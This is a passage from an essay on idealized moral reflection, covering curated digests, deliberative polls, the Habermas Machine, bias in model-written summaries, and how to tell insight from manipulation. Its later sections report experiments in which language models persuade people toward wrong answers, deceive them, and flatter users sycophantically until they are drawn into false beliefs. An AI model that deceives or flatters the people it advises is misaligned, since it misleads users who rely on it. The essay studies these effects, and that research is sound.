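Wide reflective equilibrium requires more reading than anyone could finish. A curator can reduce the material to a digest, a short summary of the main facts and arguments on a question. Most people already rely on summaries for subjects they have no time to study, and organisers of public consultations have tried to make theirs fair since at least the 1990s.

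### The case for a digest

One copy of Marta, the meat-eater in the earlier example, read the published arguments for months and reached no verdict, probably in part because of repetition. Many articles on a moral question restate the same few arguments, and someone who reads them all may confuse how often an argument appears with how good it is. A digest can reduce this risk by giving each argument once.

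A curator can also improve on the originals. A reader who comes across a weak defence of a view may dismiss the view too. A good curator finds the strongest defence, states it plainly and puts the best reply next to it, so that the reader still remembers the defence when judging the reply.

A reflector with limited time will read only a fraction of the material, and a fraction someone has chosen carefully is probably better than one that depends on habit or luck. A digest can therefore be worth providing even if it isn't as good as reading everything.

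### How organisers prepare a briefing

In a Deliberative Poll, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin introduced, organisers survey a representative sample of the public, let them learn about and discuss an issue, and then survey them again. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, call the argument for the method counterfactual because it concerns what people would think if they were better informed. This makes the method fairly similar to idealized reflection.

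The organisers usually proceed as follows.

1. They fix the list of proposals that participants will consider.
2. They prepare a briefing document with arguments for and against each proposal. Advisory groups check it, and according to Stanford University, where Fishkin's team works, these groups are themselves balanced.
3. They offer the briefing in several lengths. The Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford supplies a long document, executive summaries and videos of about five minutes, and tells participants not to worry if they can't finish the document.
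4. Participants discuss the proposals in small groups with a moderator and agree on questions for panels of experts who disagree with one another, a feature that the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room* project also used.
5. Participants rate the briefing and the experts.

Participants often change their opinions, so it matters a good deal who wrote the briefing. Stanford's organisers answer doubts about neutrality partly by citing the very high ratings participants give. Those ratings are some evidence against obvious slant, but participants can't easily notice a missing argument. Balance in the later steps also can't make up for an option missing from the list in step 1.

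### Who chooses the witnesses

Citizens' juries and assemblies rely more on witnesses who give evidence in person. In *Experts and evidence in deliberation*, Roberts, Lightbody and colleagues (2020) studied three juries on onshore wind farms in Scotland, with 47 members in all, and compared them with nine other projects on environmental topics.

A board drew up a list of possible witnesses for the wind farm juries, and the organisers approached 25 people to get seven. One was a board member who stepped in because the organisers could find nobody else. They had invited several women, but none could attend. Each jury heard one "neutral" witness, who explained the background, two witnesses in favour of wind farms and two against. The witnesses spoke for 10 to 15 minutes each, and each session ended with about 20 minutes of questions. The witnesses later answered the remaining questions by email,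 and the organisers gave jurors a handbook of published information.

The jurors found the neutral witness helpful, but they and other witnesses doubted that he was neutral. All the witnesses disliked the debate format, most of them because a complex issue has more than two sides. They tended to think their own evidence was sound and their opponents' was misleading. The organisers had asked to see slides in advance, but no witness sent any.

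Roberts and colleagues rank the ways of choosing witnesses by how much control they give the jurors. Letting the jurors name the witnesses ranks first, an oversight panel's recommendations rank nearer the bottom, and recommendations from the body that commissioned the jury rank last. However, people new to a subject may not know whom they need to hear, or may pick witnesses who agree with them. A large jury on nuclear power in South Australia compromised by choosing from 200 candidates, of whom a group of stakeholders had suggested 160 and the jurors had added 40.

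Someone also has to choose the oversight panel, and that choice affects how balanced the panel is and therefore how balanced the evidence is. According to *Inclusion and diversity among expert witnesses in deliberative mini-publics* (2022), there is no detailed and transparent account of how organisers select experts or the people who oversee them.

### The Habermas Machine

A language model can write a summary in seconds. The best-known early attempt to use a language model for public deliberation is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, mostly in groups of about five.

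Each member of a group privately wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model then drafted many group statements. A second model used each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts. The system combined the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election, using a rule that stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote. The members ranked the best drafts themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner, and the system used these to produce revised statements in the same way.

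In 75 groups, a sixth person, who had been trained and promised a bonus for success, wrote a rival statement. Members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. Groups became less divided after deliberation, with the gap between the shares of members on each side of a question growing by about eight percentage points. The gap didn't change in groups that only read and rated one another's opinions.

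The researchers also estimated how much weight the statements gave to minority opinions. Minorities made up 29% of the groups on average. The first statements gave their opinions a weight of 0.29, almost exactly in proportion, and the revised statements gave them 0.36. So criticism from people who felt left out seems to have increased the weight given to minority opinions, although opinions still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

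These are good results for a mediator, but a reflector has different needs. The system chooses the statement that the group is most likely to endorse, which may leave out the argument most likely to change someone's mind if most of the group dislikes it. The system also doesn't check facts. When Tessler and colleagues ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people, they left out the usual expert testimony, and they acknowledge that ill-informed opinions may produce an ill-informed statement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a related criticism from Volpe, who argues that a system built to maximize consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation.

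*Habermolt* (2026) reviews some later systems with other aims. The platform Pol.is groups people by how they vote on one another's statements, which shows where they disagree. Fish and colleagues developed a method for choosing several statements that together represent a population proportionally. *Habermolt* itself explores letting AI representatives deliberate for people, because human attention still limits the other systems. For a reflector, a set of opposing statements is probably more useful than one agreed statement.

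In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) warn that a system summarizing a very large group might produce short, bland statements that everyone can accept. They suggest summarizing in layers. A thousand residents would form 100 tables of ten, and the system would write a statement for each table, then one for each cluster of ten tables, and finally one for everybody. Residents could read the statements at each level and see where their own view had disappeared. Nobody has yet shown that this works with real groups of that size.

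### What model-written summaries leave out

Researchers have since measured what language models omit or alter when they summarize. Most of the models they tested are older than the best current ones, so the exact figures may be out of date.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) compared 18 models on 3,000 opinions that Americans had written about ten questions. In a further test, the models summarized 1,000 opinions at a time, and a separate model, trained on human ratings, scored how well each summary represented each opinion, from 0 to 1. Every model's summaries scored lower for people who thought their opinion differed from most Americans', by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI changes life. Opinions that were unusual in content also scored lower, by 0.03 to 0.04 on average. Randomly chosen groups of the same size showed almost no difference. The gaps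 are small, and the scoring model agreed only moderately with human raters, but in nearly all the comparisons the less typical opinions were represented less well.

One of the unusual opinions was that tariffs are good for public discourse because they restart conversations about race. A politician who wants to know what the public thinks can safely ignore this opinion, but it may be the most useful one for a reflector, who has probably already heard the common arguments. A summary that accurately represents a population may therefore be a poor input for reflection.

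A speaker's position in a debate can also affect how well a summary represents them. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) had five models summarize 50 debates in the European Parliament, then had another model reconstruct each speech from the summary alone. A poor reconstruction meant that the summary had left the speaker out or misreported them. Most of the models covered speakers in the middle of a debate worst, and two small models left out many of them entirely. Left-of-centre parties were also represented better. Telling the models to give every speaker equal attention didn't help. Summarizing each speech separately before combining the results reduced the effect of speaking order, but differences between parties and languages remained.

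Summaries can also change the tone of a text while keeping its facts. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, checked 41,331 summaries of American news articles. On average, the article supported 82.8% of a summary's sentences and contradicted 2.5%. The summaries toned down the anger in 56.1% of the articles that expressed it, and almost never added anger to those that didn't. They also softened 41.2% of pro-Republican articles and 22.6% of anti-Republican ones. Xia and colleagues think this difference may simply reflect how views were expressed in the original articles.

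Calm summaries aren't obviously better for someone working out their values, though a reader who wants the news without heated language may well prefer them. Sidgwick wanted the reflector's forecast to be emotional as well as intellectual, and a calm summary of an angry report on a slaughterhouse might give Marta every fact in the report and still leave her unmoved. If the anger was justified, she has lost something, and the curator needs a moral view to decide whether it was.

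### What counts as balance

Researchers need a definition of an unslanted summary to measure slant, and they disagree on what it should be. In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026) tested 13 models on news stories that left-wing, centrist and right-wing outlets had all covered. One of their measures counts a summary as fair if it gives each political position equal space, while another requires each position to have the same share of the summary as it had in the sources.

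Suppose that six of ten articles come from the left, three from the centre and one from the right. No summary of them can be both proportional and equal. A proportional summary gives the three sides 60%, 30% and 10% of the space, which shows the reader how common each position is but puts the largest share 50 points above the smallest. An equal summary gives each side a third, so an unpopular position gets a fair hearing, but the single right-wing article gets more than three times its share of the sources.

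Even the direction of the slant can depend on the test. Huang and colleagues found that models gave too little space to centrist views and too much to partisan ones. In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) found that summaries from nine models drifted towards centrist framing instead. The two studies used different models, materials and scoring methods, so both findings may be correct for what each study measured.

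Moral arguments are harder to balance than news articles because there is no obvious thing to count. A curator could allocate space by how many philosophers hold a view, how many ordinary people hold it, or how strong its arguments are. The result also depends on how the curator divides the views. If Marta's digest has one page for eating meat and one against, the utilitarian objection to suffering shares a page with the argument that animals have rights. If each theory gets its own page, the opponents of meat get two pages and its defenders get one. The Habermas Machine's voting rule handles near-identical drafts, but it can't determine whether two arguments are versions of the same one.

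The curator must also decide which views to include. Roberts and colleagues reviewed a British climate summit whose five speakers included no opponent. That may have been reasonable, since giving half the time to someone who denies a well-established fact would mislead the audience about the evidence. But a curator in a slaveholding society might have left out abolitionists with equal confidence. Leaving out false factual claims is easier to defend than leaving out moral views, because the reflector is supposed to work out which moral views to accept.

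### The curator's influence

The curator may leave out a detail that seems minor but would have changed the reflector's mind. The curator can't solve this by keeping every fact that would change what the reflector wants, because that requires knowing how the reflector would react to each one, which would make the reflection almost unnecessary.

This gives the curator power over the result, even if the curator doesn't intend to mislead. Marta's digest ended with the true statement that informed people disagree, which reassured her. If the curator had ended with the equally true statement that many people who study the question give up meat, she might have given it up too.

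As a defender could point out, everyone who writes a book or teaches a class has this kind of power, but ordinary readers can later pick up another book. The problem is more serious if a reflector reads one digest and other people then treat the reflector's conclusion as settled. Revel and Pénigaud recommend using AI-written syntheses of public opinion as "compasses" that suggest a direction, and they warn against making the results binding. An idealized reflector's verdict could also be advisory, though this would disappoint anyone who wanted a powerful AI to be bound by it.

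### Checks on the curator

The most obvious safeguard is to use several independent curators, preferably including committed supporters of each view. A supporter is more likely than a neutral summarizer to know the best argument for their side, and will notice if an opponent has misdescribed it. Using several language models may provide less independence than it seems to. Every model in the 2025 comparison did a worse job of representing people who thought they were in a minority, so combining those models' summaries would probably have kept the bias. Huang and colleagues also had a large model choose the fairest of several summaries, but neither this nor special instructions to the models stopped the summaries from changing the tone towards the people they named.

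Another safeguard is to keep the sources open. Each sentence of a digest could link to the passage it is based on, and the layers that Tessler and colleagues propose would let a reader trace a general statement back to the opinions it came from. They also suggest using AI critics, since one earlier experiment found that AI assistance helped people spot more flaws in summaries. Roberts and colleagues favour publishing recordings of witnesses' evidence so that outsiders can challenge it. A curator who misquotes an open source risks being caught, but omissions are harder to catch because a reader who has time only for the digest won't know which source to open.

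Researchers could also compare the conclusions that different digests lead to. This is hard with one person, who can't forget the first digest before reading the second, but identical copies of a simulated reflector could each read a different one. If Marta's copies reached the same verdict from digests by a farmer, a vegetarian campaigner and a moral philosopher, the choice of curator would matter much less. If they disagreed, the researchers could add material from one digest to another, one piece at a time, until the verdict changed, and then examine in full the piece that changed it.

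Even if the copies agreed, all the curators might have missed the same argument. The curators might also still disagree after seeing and answering each other's work, for example because they weighed an animal's death differently. Somebody would then have to decide which digest to trust, or let the reflector go to the library and choose.

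## Letting the reflector choose, and screening out manipulative arguments

A reflector who decides what to read, whom to ask and when to stop doesn't depend on anyone else's summary. If they reach a strange conclusion, they can at least trace it to their own decisions about how to think, and nobody else has secretly withheld a book that would have changed their mind.

### Gloor's reflection environment

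Lukas Gloor describes such an arrangement in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, the last essay in a series defending moral anti-realism (roughly, the view that no moral truths exist independently of what people think). He distinguishes the reflection environment, meaning everything the reflector could use, from the reflection strategy, meaning how the reflector uses it.

His favourite environment is something like a comfortable house on a lake in the forest. The reflector has a well-meaning, superintelligent AI adviser that knows the main schools of philosophy and tries to give neutral advice. The reflector can talk with simulated historical figures and study how other people's reflection ended. The adviser can also run experiments in virtual reality on copies of the reflector. One copy might grow up in a poorer family, and another might read the same philosophers in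 a different order. The copies then report what they learned. If a copy has learned something it can't put into words, the reflector may let that copy make the final decision. Whoever is in charge at the end gives the adviser an exact statement of the reflector's values.

In the earlier example, four copies of Marta received different material about eating meat. In Gloor's house she could run that experiment herself and read all four reports. But each report would be another digest, written by a copy the material had already changed.

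Gloor also considers a more structured environment, in which an AI writes a tree of yes-or-no questions and the person's answers sort them into a type, as in a personality quiz. He wouldn't want to use it, because people would understand and control too little of the process. He grants that its designer could at least make sure it never produced a fanatic.

### Conservative and open-minded strategies

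A reflector with a conservative strategy protects some opinions from change. Gloor calls these convictions. A reflector with an open-minded strategy tries to learn as much as possible before settling anything. Most people would fall somewhere in between. For example, someone might be certain that she wants to help others but undecided about whether it is good to create new happy people.

If a reflector is so conservative that nothing could change their mind, the choice of inputs doesn't matter. A reflector who always stayed open-minded would never finish reflecting, so even an open-minded reflector has to become more conservative at some point. If there were a moral truth that the reflector could recognize, they should do this when they recognized it. Gloor thinks that there probably isn't one, and that people can make an idea like "doing good impartially" precise in several defensible ways,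 so he doubts that any one moment is right for everybody.

He recommends open-mindedness to people who don't yet understand the options well, since many intelligent and decent people in the past failed to notice moral catastrophes around them. But he also sees a case for forming some convictions before the reflection starts. People have much more practice thinking about basic moral questions than designing a series of simulated lives, so their judgment about the moral questions may be more reliable. And someone who doubts they could resist unwanted changes may reasonably decide not to expose their most important values to the process.

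In a comment on the essay, the computer engineer Wei Dai asked how anyone could form a conviction today if a persuasive argument might overturn it later. Dai could think of only two ways, fixing the belief in place or avoiding the argument, and both seemed dangerous. Gloor replied that a conviction is little more than great confidence that one won't change one's mind, and that people can stay open to changes made through a process they endorse. Gloor's reply describes convictions well enough, but the reflector still has to work out which processes to endorse.

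### What the reflector doesn't get to choose

Suppose Marta asks the adviser for the best argument against eating meat. The adviser has to decide which argument is best and how to word it. Gloor acknowledges that an adviser can't be completely neutral, because it needs some method of doing philosophy and its choice of words will affect the person it advises. In this respect, the adviser is a curator who writes a new digest for each question. Marta can ask for opposing arguments only if she realizes that there are some.

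The environment also requires decisions. Years alone in the house could make the reflector lonely or bored, with unknown effects on their values. Company would help, but the reflector might then try to impress the others or drift towards the values of the people they love. The reflector could have the adviser make them more intelligent, if they would still trust the judgment of the person they became. Gloor also points out that the outside world is paused during the reflection, so no one is waiting for the reflector's help. The reflector would therefore lack the desperation that leads some people to devote their lives to a cause. Gloor leaves open whether this would be an improvement.

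Making these decisions requires some view about which influences improve moral thinking and which distort it. Gloor argues that if people are qualified to form such views before reflection begins, they may also be qualified to form other moral convictions at that point. He quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who concludes that people can't forever try to approximate the selves they would become and must at some point "actively create" themselves.

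A defender of self-direction could answer that the reflector can test the set-up in the same way as a set of digests, for example by repeating the reflection with and without company and comparing the results. If the results differ, Gloor would say that the person's values are under-defined, meaning that even all the facts about the person don't pick out one set of values as theirs. Some people could live with that, but it would disappoint anyone who entered the house to find out what they really valued.

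### The novel and the experience machine

Carlsmith describes two influences that a self-directed reflector might encounter. One is a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or direct logical errors. A woman who thinks of herself as an altruist learns that it would convert her too. She currently thinks of this as brainwashing, but if she reads the novel, she will think it showed her a more compelling way to live.

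There is a good case for including the novel. Someone who avoids every book that might change her mind can protect any belief, and her altruism may depend on never having taken the alternative seriously. But the novel might persuade by making its selfish characters charming and everyone who needs help tiresome. Readers would then learn nothing about actual people in need, even if they learned nothing false. On Sobel's view, inputs should help the reflector respond to things as they really are, and a book like this could easily make that harder. The novel probably belongs among the inputs if the reader also gets material to check it against, such as memoirs by people who grew up with an egoist for a father.

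Carlsmith's other case is a machine that produces bliss. People who use it come to regard time in the machine as the highest good, because it rewards their brains so strongly. The reward is the same kind that people get from travel, good food or love. A man who cares more about friendship and achievement than about pleasure learns that he too would change his mind if he tried it.

The machine's users can say that they know what the bliss is like and he doesn't. But a strong enough reward might attach people to almost anything that came with it. Ideally, the man would learn what the bliss is like without becoming attached to it, but nobody knows how to arrange that. He could send in a copy, but the copy might report that nothing else matters, as an addict might. Gloor worries about similar traps, such as one where a reflector enters a simulation to study pleasure and stays for centuries, forgetting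 most of their original ideals. It seems reasonable to leave the machine out, at least until the reflector has settled everything else, though a hedonist would say that this assumes the machine's users are wrong.

### Telling insight from manipulation

One test is whether the same method of persuasion would have worked for any conclusion. If an orator could have convinced the reflector of the opposite just as easily, the reflector's agreement is no evidence for the orator's claim. The test excludes Arbital's rotating spiral of pixels but not the novel, which may work only because of its subject and may have no equally effective counterpart in favour of altruism. The test also rules out some influences that seem harmless. People come to love the town and family they grew up in, and would have loved a different town and family as much, but few of them conclude that someone has manipulated them.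 The result can also depend on how one describes the method, since reading novels can lead to almost any conclusion, while reading this particular novel leads to one.

One could also ask whether the person would agree to the influence beforehand. This respects the altruist's wish not to become an egoist, but also the wish of a slaveholder who won't read a former slave's memoir because he has heard that it turns people into abolitionists. It also fails to protect someone careless enough to agree to look at the pixels. One could instead ask what the person would agree to if better informed, but that answer would have to come from another idealized reflector, and someone would have to choose that reflector's inputs too.

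Asking for the person's approval afterwards gives the right answer about the memoir, because a slaveholder who has become an abolitionist will probably be glad he read it. But the novel's readers and the machine's users are glad too, because an influence that can change someone's values can usually change their opinion of the influence as well. Requiring approval both before and after would keep out the novel, but it would also keep out the memoir, and it would still admit the pixels if a careless person was happy with the result.

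AI researchers have tried to define manipulation by how it works. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's scrutiny, whereas manipulation deliberately circumvents or weakens their capacity to reason. This definition is useful for testing a chatbot, but it is harder to apply to the novelist, who may sincerely believe every word of the book, or to the machine, which doesn't argue for anything. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, says an AI distorts someone's moral judgments when it changes them in ways that don't reflect the person's "authentic values". A reflector can't apply that standard directly, because the reflection is meant to discover what those values are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers still disagree about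 how to separate manipulation from legitimate influence.

The tests may work better as warnings than as filters. When an influence fails one of them, the reflector could expose a single copy of itself to it, ask that copy to explain its new view in plain words, and see whether the unexposed copies find the explanation convincing. Carlsmith imagines something like this, with a crowd of copies watching over the one who explores. The pixels would fail because the copy who saw them would have no reasons to give. The method works less well for experiences that people can't put into words. A copy who had watched the slaughterhouse film might be able to do little more than tell the others to watch it too.

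### Does the truth have an advantage?

Screening would matter much less if true claims were reliably easier to argue for than false ones. The reflector could then listen to everyone and expect to be persuaded of the true claims. Researchers can't directly test whether this holds for moral claims, but they can test it on questions with known answers.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), 888 people took a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers. Some worked alone. The others chatted about each question with either a human persuader or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers randomly told the persuader to argue for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answer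 the persuader had argued for.

People who worked alone answered 70.2% of the questions correctly. The others did better or worse depending on what the persuader was arguing for:

| Persuader | Accuracy when the persuader argued for the right answer | Accuracy when the persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |

Overall, quiz takers chose Claude's answer 67.5% of the time and the human persuader's 59.9% of the time. Claude's lead over the humans was 3.5 percentage points when both argued for the truth and 10.3 points when both argued for a falsehood. Compared with people who worked alone, quiz takers were about 12 points more accurate when Claude argued for the truth and about 15 points less accurate when it argued for a falsehood. This comparison understates the effect of truthful persuasion a little, because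 people who already get 70% right have less room to improve. Still, there is no sign that Claude had to argue for the truth to be persuasive. In a follow-up, the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 did significantly better than the human persuaders only when it was deceiving people.

Liu and colleagues suspect that Claude succeeded partly because it sounded certain, since it used words like "absolutely" and "completely" more often than the humans did. Its lead shrank by about a point with each question, and the decline was clear only when it argued for wrong answers, so people did become harder to fool.

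Later experiments suggest that this depends on what people already know. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used reasoning questions, such as whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it were the same size. Its pooled estimate from four experiments was that people who began with 50% confidence in their answer were almost as easy to move to a false answer as to a true one. Among those who began with 90% confidence, the truth had an advantage of about 17 points, mainly because people who were confidently right were hard to mislead. This advantage seems to have come more from people keeping correct answers than from people learning them. That is discouraging for a reflector, who most needs help with questions they are unsure about.

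In one of these experiments, a language model gave either consistently good or consistently bad advice on four questions and then argued for a wrong answer on a fifth. When people had learned the correct answer after each question, 67% of those with the good adviser accepted its final, wrong answer, compared with 21% of those with the bad one. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Moral questions offer no such feedback, so Marta has no comparable way to discover that her adviser on eating meat is unreliable. Jones and colleagues also found that advisers who flattered people in their first message were more likely to persuade them, although the experiments didn't assign flattery at random.

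A rule against false statements seems to help. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had nearly 4,000 Americans each discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model. In the first of four studies, belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the model argued for it and fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against it. People rated the model as more informative and its arguments as better when it promoted the theory. But a second conversation that corrected the false claims more than reversed the increase in belief. In another study, the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments. It then raised belief by 4.6 points, about a third as much as in the first study, and remained roughly as good at debunking.

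So a reflector should probably have one adviser who follows such a rule and another who checks the first. But the rule wouldn't keep out the egoist novel, which contains no false statements. A believer in moral truth could hope that moral truths are easier to defend than facts about billiard balls, but these experiments give no reason to expect it. A subjectivist can't hope for this, and still needs a test for which kinds of persuasion to allow.

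### Advisers built around the person's own values

If no adviser can be neutral, each reflector could have one that shares their values. *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (Lang 2025) defends personalized AI advisers of this kind. An adviser with a fixed creed, such as a utilitarian chatbot, has little to offer people who don't already lean towards that creed, and it will keep defending the creed if they come to doubt it. A personalized adviser would instead model both the user as she is and the person she hopes to become, and its advice would aim to bring her closer to that ideal.

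Suppose the user is a lapsed vegetarian who has said she wants to give up meat again, and a generous host offers her a meat dish. The adviser suggests she decline. She answers that she no longer sees that goal as her own. The adviser may have misunderstood her from the beginning, her values may have changed, or she may just want the meat and be making excuses. Lang calls this difficulty the Anchoring Problem. An adviser that "drops anchor" holds her to the values she started with, even if she has outgrown them, while one that "chases the horizon" accepts every change she reports, including the excuses.

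An adviser that simply agrees with the user can entrench her views too. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) uses a simple model in which a user tells a chatbot her hypothesis and asks for evidence. An unbiased chatbot would draw examples from the world as it is, while a sycophantic one draws them as if her hypothesis were true. If she takes these examples for independent evidence, each one makes her more confident, although she learns nothing new about the world. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a chatbot that picks whichever statement, true or false, best supports what the user has just said. Even a perfectly rational user can become nearly certain of something false if she believes the chatbot is impartial. Such an adviser could have reinforced Marta's assumption that farm animals mostly live decent lives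 by repeatedly giving her true stories about contented pigs.

Lang proposes co-reasoning, in which the adviser and the user reason together. The adviser would ask the vegetarian why meat no longer seems wrong to her, what she felt when it told her to decline, and whether she has ever found an ambition too demanding and then lived up to it. She could demand reasons from the adviser in return. A sudden, large and poorly explained change would need more justification than a small one. The adviser couldn't overrule her, but it could refuse to revise its picture of her until she had explained herself.

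This would make it harder to make excuses and stop the adviser from agreeing with everything. Lang also considers an aspiring eugenicist, whose adviser might strengthen his resolve. Designers could exclude the most repugnant values, but that would make them curators. Lang prefers to reply that close self-examination should tend to weaken bad values. That may be true, but he offers no evidence, and some people become more committed to a view the more they have to defend it.

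Co-reasoning also gives the user's existing values an advantage, because she has to justify abandoning them but not keeping them. Lang mentions Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is wrong. Huck could not have justified the change to an adviser, and his guilt would have looked like a sign that he was betraying his real values. Lang accepts that such feelings are fallible evidence, so a good adviser might have given Huck the benefit of the doubt. But Huck changed because he travelled down the river with Jim, which fits Lang's expectation that a good adviser would often send users away to spend time with other people.

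## Evidence: what added facts do to political opinions

The choice of facts matters to a reflector's conclusions only if facts can change what people want as well as what they believe. A man who learns that his country has half as many immigrants as he thought may still want the government to admit fewer. Political scientists and economists have measured changes in both beliefs and preferences, mostly by asking ordinary citizens about taxes, immigration and elections. Opinions on these questions depend partly on values and partly on guesses about what policies do, so the results are only indirect evidence of what a reflector would ultimately value.

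### Simulating an informed public

Nobody can make a whole electorate well informed and then ask it to vote again. Researchers could instead look at the opinions of the people in most surveys who already know a lot about politics, but these people tend to be richer and better educated than everyone else, and they may want different things for reasons unrelated to knowledge.

Researchers try to get around this by estimating what each person would think if they knew more but had the same background. *The case for modelled democracy* (Ahlstrom-Vij, 2022) describes the usual procedure.

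1. Interviewers ask people which policies they favour, record details such as age, income, religion and party, and give them a short quiz about politics.
2. The researcher fits a regression, a statistical model that estimates how likely a person is to favour a policy, given their quiz score and background.
3. The researcher raises everyone's quiz score to the maximum, leaves everything else as it was, and uses the model to estimate each person's opinion again.
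4. The average of the new estimates is the simulated informed opinion. The gap between it and actual opinion is the information effect.

In a common version, the probability that a person favours the policy is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = a + bK + Σ cⱼXⱼ + Σ dⱼKXⱼ

Here K is the quiz score on a scale from 0 to 1, and the Xⱼ are the background characteristics. The regression finds the values of a, b, cⱼ and dⱼ that best fit the survey. The KXⱼ terms allow the effect of knowledge to vary with background. For example, knowledge might make union members keener on a tax and shopkeepers less keen. The researcher then sets K to 1 to simulate full knowledge.

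An invented example shows how this differs from polling the informed. Suppose half the population lives in cities and half in the country. In the country, 30% of uninformed people and 50% of informed people support a new railway; in the cities, 60% and 70% do. One in five country people and three in five city people are informed. Actual support is then 34% in the country and 66% in the cities, or 50% overall. Simulated support is 50% in the country and 70% in the cities, or 60% overall. A poll of informed people alone would give 65%, because three-quarters of them live in cities.

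The political scientist Larry Bartels applied the method to the six American presidential elections from 1972 to 1992 in *Uninformed votes* (1996). On average, a voter's actual probability of choosing a candidate differed from the simulated one by about ten percentage points. Bartels later restated this result in *The Irrational Electorate*, writing that actual votes fell about halfway between how people would have voted if fully informed and how they would have voted by flipping coins.

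Many of these errors cancelled out across the electorate, but actual election results still differed from the simulated ones by an average of three points. Sitting presidents did almost five points better than they would have with informed voters, and Democrats almost two points better. Ahlstrom-Vij notes that the same candidates would still have won all six elections. Differences are more likely to matter where voters have more parties to choose from. In similar simulations, informed voters would probably have changed the outcome of one of six Canadian elections and two of six Swedish ones.

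Althaus's *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* (2003) studied policy opinions instead of votes. Actual and simulated informed opinion differed by an average of 6.5 points for the public as a whole and 12.8 points for individuals. The simulated informed public was less conservative on the environment and equal rights, but more conservative on morality and the proper limits of government. On nearly half of the questions about governance, knowledge changed what the public as a whole seemed to prefer.

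Martin Gilens (2001), in *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences*, objected that a general quiz leaves out the facts that matter for a particular policy. Someone can know who the Speaker of the House is without knowing whether crime is rising or how little of the federal budget goes to foreign aid. Using surveys and randomized experiments, Gilens found that such specific facts changed people's opinions, especially among those who already knew a lot about politics, perhaps because they could see what the facts implied. If this is right, simulations that use a general quiz may miss some effects of information, since even people with perfect scores lack many of the specific facts.

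### What a quiz score stands for

The simulations may also exaggerate the effect of knowledge. People who know a lot about politics are probably more curious than average, more comfortable with abstract argument, and more likely to have grown up in families that argued about the news. These traits may affect their opinions directly. Suppose curious people both read newspapers and like living among foreigners. The regression will show that newspaper readers favour immigration, and will predict that an incurious man would too if he knew what they know. But giving him the newspaper might not change his opinion, because he would still be incurious.

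In a 2011 article on political behaviour, including voting and participation, Matthew Levendusky tried to correct for such differences. He concluded that the effects of general political information are "much smaller than previous estimates suggest" (quoted by the blog What People Know, 2011). Specific information could still matter, as Gilens thought it did.

Ahlstrom-Vij's example shows how much the estimate can depend on which background characteristics are included. He used a 2017 survey of British voters that included six knowledge questions. In his sample, 49.4% had voted to remain in the European Union. He estimated that 54.5% would have supported remaining if everyone had been fully informed. When he dropped party and union membership from the background characteristics, the estimate rose to 55.7%. When he instead added a measure of authoritarian attitudes, it fell to 51.9%, which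 cut the information effect from 5.1 points to 2.5.

He is somewhat reassured that all three versions point in the same direction. He also has a reason to leave authoritarianism out. Learning about politics early in life might affect whether someone develops an authoritarian disposition, and holding the disposition fixed would then hide part of the effect of knowledge. But authoritarian people might instead be less inclined to learn about politics, in which case the smaller estimate would be closer to the truth. A survey that measures knowledge and authoritarianism at the same time can't show which explanation is right.

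It is also unclear what the simulation adds when it raises someone's score. Ahlstrom-Vij argues that people who can name several foreign leaders rarely know only the names, so the quiz is a good sign of wider knowledge. That seems right, but then a perfect score represents years of following politics, along with the habits and loyalties people pick up along the way. A curator who wanted to reproduce the effect would not know which of these to supply.

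Some of what politically engaged people pick up is false. Bartels describes a 1988 survey in which most strong Democrats said that inflation had got worse under Ronald Reagan, when it had fallen from 13.5% to 4.1%. He adds that people who do well on political quizzes are often the most prone to such mistakes. Even accurate information can have less effect on preferences than it seems to. During the 2000 election, many Americans learned where the candidates stood on privatizing Social Security, the public pension system. Gabriel Lenz found that hardly anyone switched candidates, and that most of those who learned their candidate's position adopted it. By election day, voters' opinions on the issue therefore matched their choice of candidate, as if the issue had decided their vote.

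Ahlstrom-Vij wants to use simulated opinion to decide real elections, a proposal that somewhat resembles Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition. He argues that people's informed preferences are their real ones. Suppose a voter backs a cut in immigration only because she thinks it will help the economy, and then learns that it hurts it. She will regret her own vote more than a stranger's identical vote, and he thinks this is because she acted against what she wanted all along. This explains her case well, but she was mistaken only about how to get something she already wanted, like Lonnie with his glass of milk. If years of following politics had changed what she cared about, it would be harder to say that she had held the new preference from the beginning.

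### Experiments with facts about inequality

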